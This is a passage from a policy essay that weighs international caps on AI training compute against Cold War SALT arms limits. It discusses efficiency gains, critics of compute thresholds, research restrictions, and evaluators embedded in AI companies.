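Other evidence suggests that a compute cap would restrain AI more than the launcher freeze restrained warheads. If software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, compute accounts for the other 54 per cent, and a cap would stop that part of the growth at once. The launcher freeze stopped much less growth on the American side, where the number of launchers had already stopped rising.

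Some of the progress credited to software may also depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer and its refinements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the advantage kept growing with scale, developers gained more from it each year by training larger models. The paper puts total efficiency gains at 3,360-fold and attributes 88 per cent of them, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of about 2.6.

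If that pattern holds, past rates overstate what developers could achieve under a cap. The result is uncertain, though, because it extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ and did not test post-training. Ho also notes that AI improved considerably in the year before the February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

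Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments, not to the final training of the models they release. Some methods that look good in small trials fail in large ones, so a developer who could not run large trials would find it harder to tell which ideas work. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it omits the bottleneck that a cap would create.

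A determined developer could still learn something from small trials. The Transformer's 26-fold saving was already visible at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in about half a minute. No workable treaty could forbid experiments of that size.

How much AI capability could grow therefore depends largely on what governments cap. A threshold on training runs would leave a company free to use its remaining chips for experiments, longer reasoning and large teams of agents. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict all of these, along with ordinary civilian uses. Such a limit would be closer to a treaty that limited missile flight tests as well as silos.

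### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics doubt that compute is the right thing to limit. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, accept that chips are easy to count but consider them a poor guide to harm. Their best example is the Ukrainian military, which uses AI models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors with roughly one-fourteenth the power of Nvidia's H200. They also note that Chinese companies trained leading models on chips that American export controls allowed.

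Their other objection is political. They argue that without an agreed definition of the harm, officials can move a compute threshold whenever commercial priorities change. The US government issued a broad set of compute-based export rules in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind them. In December 2025 it approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers.

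Small military models are a decisive argument against using a compute threshold to control drones or targeting software. The argument is weaker against an agreement on the most capable general models, which still need enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI compared rich and poor developers and concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference through new ideas, imitation and distillation combined, which supports the defenders on this point.

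But they can stay close behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best models with publicly available weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Four months is very little for a government that wants a lasting lead over a rival or wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. A cap that bound everyone would do more, because it would also stop the leaders from producing the larger models that others copy.

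### Lowering the threshold over time

The simplest remedy is to lower the limit on training compute as methods improve. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their limit would become more capable, "potentially much more", even before a treaty took effect, and their draft allows the thresholds to change. The table shows how far a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to keep attainable capability constant, and how long 16 H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, would take to reach the lowered limit.

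| Years after the start | Limit if efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year | Time on 16 H100s | Limit if efficiency rises tenfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 4 × 10²³ | 10 months | 10²³ | 10 weeks |
| 3 | 6 × 10²² | 7 weeks | 10²¹ | 18 hours |

In the faster case, the limit would drop below 10²² FLOP within three years, and the draft requires no monitoring below that level. Inspectors would then have to track much smaller groups of chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups and asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, but accepts that capable opponents might evade these checks. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

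Governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit, and the superpowers found it hard to agree even on fixed ceilings. If governments lowered the limit 2.5-fold a year while efficiency rose tenfold a year, developers at the limit would after three years have the equivalent of about 60 times as much compute. An expert body could revise the schedule from new measurements, but each revision would outlaw work that companies had been doing legally.

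### Restricting research

Lowering the thresholds only responds to progress, so Barnett and the draft treaty would also restrict the research that causes it. Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, the restriction would cover only work that makes general-purpose models more capable or hidden training easier, and leave most other AI research alone.

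The closest parallel in SALT to a ban on AI research is the proposed ban on developing MIRVs, which American officials thought they could verify because it covered flight tests. A ban on AI research would be much harder to verify. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the most capable models, so a secret programme that recruited many of them might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and states that refuse to open military data centres would probably refuse to open classified laboratories too.

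Automating research would weaken these checks further. Interviews and registers work because research needs people, and a country whose AI systems could do the research would need far fewer people. Research limits would therefore work best if governments adopted them early, although the danger they are meant to prevent is still hard to demonstrate at that stage.

### Testing models and placing evaluators inside companies

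Gupta and Reddie would rather rely on capability tests than on compute. They propose testing models of any size on tasks such as cyberattacks and military targeting, and updating the tests regularly. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might test each other's models to confirm that progress remained slow.

Test results depend heavily on how much effort the tester makes. McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should report a model's performance over a range of run-time budgets, because a score at one modest budget can understate what a well-funded user could achieve. SALT II classified a missile by what its type had done in tests, and an AI treaty could similarly credit each model with the best result anyone had obtained from it. That result would still be a minimum, since better tools might raise it the following month. Tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI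 Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

Evaluators who work inside a company can see what no outside test would reveal, such as unreleased models and possibly the experiments behind them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

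This is closer to on-site inspection than anything the two superpowers accepted in 1972, and people in such positions could notice a jump in efficiency long before it appeared in a public model. But the companies invited them and set the terms of their access. Both companies are American, so the United States learns nothing about Chinese laboratories from these arrangements, and Beijing would be reassured only if it trusted evaluators chosen by American companies. Training methods are also among a company's most valuable secrets, so the companies have the most reason to redact the details a rival government would most want to see.
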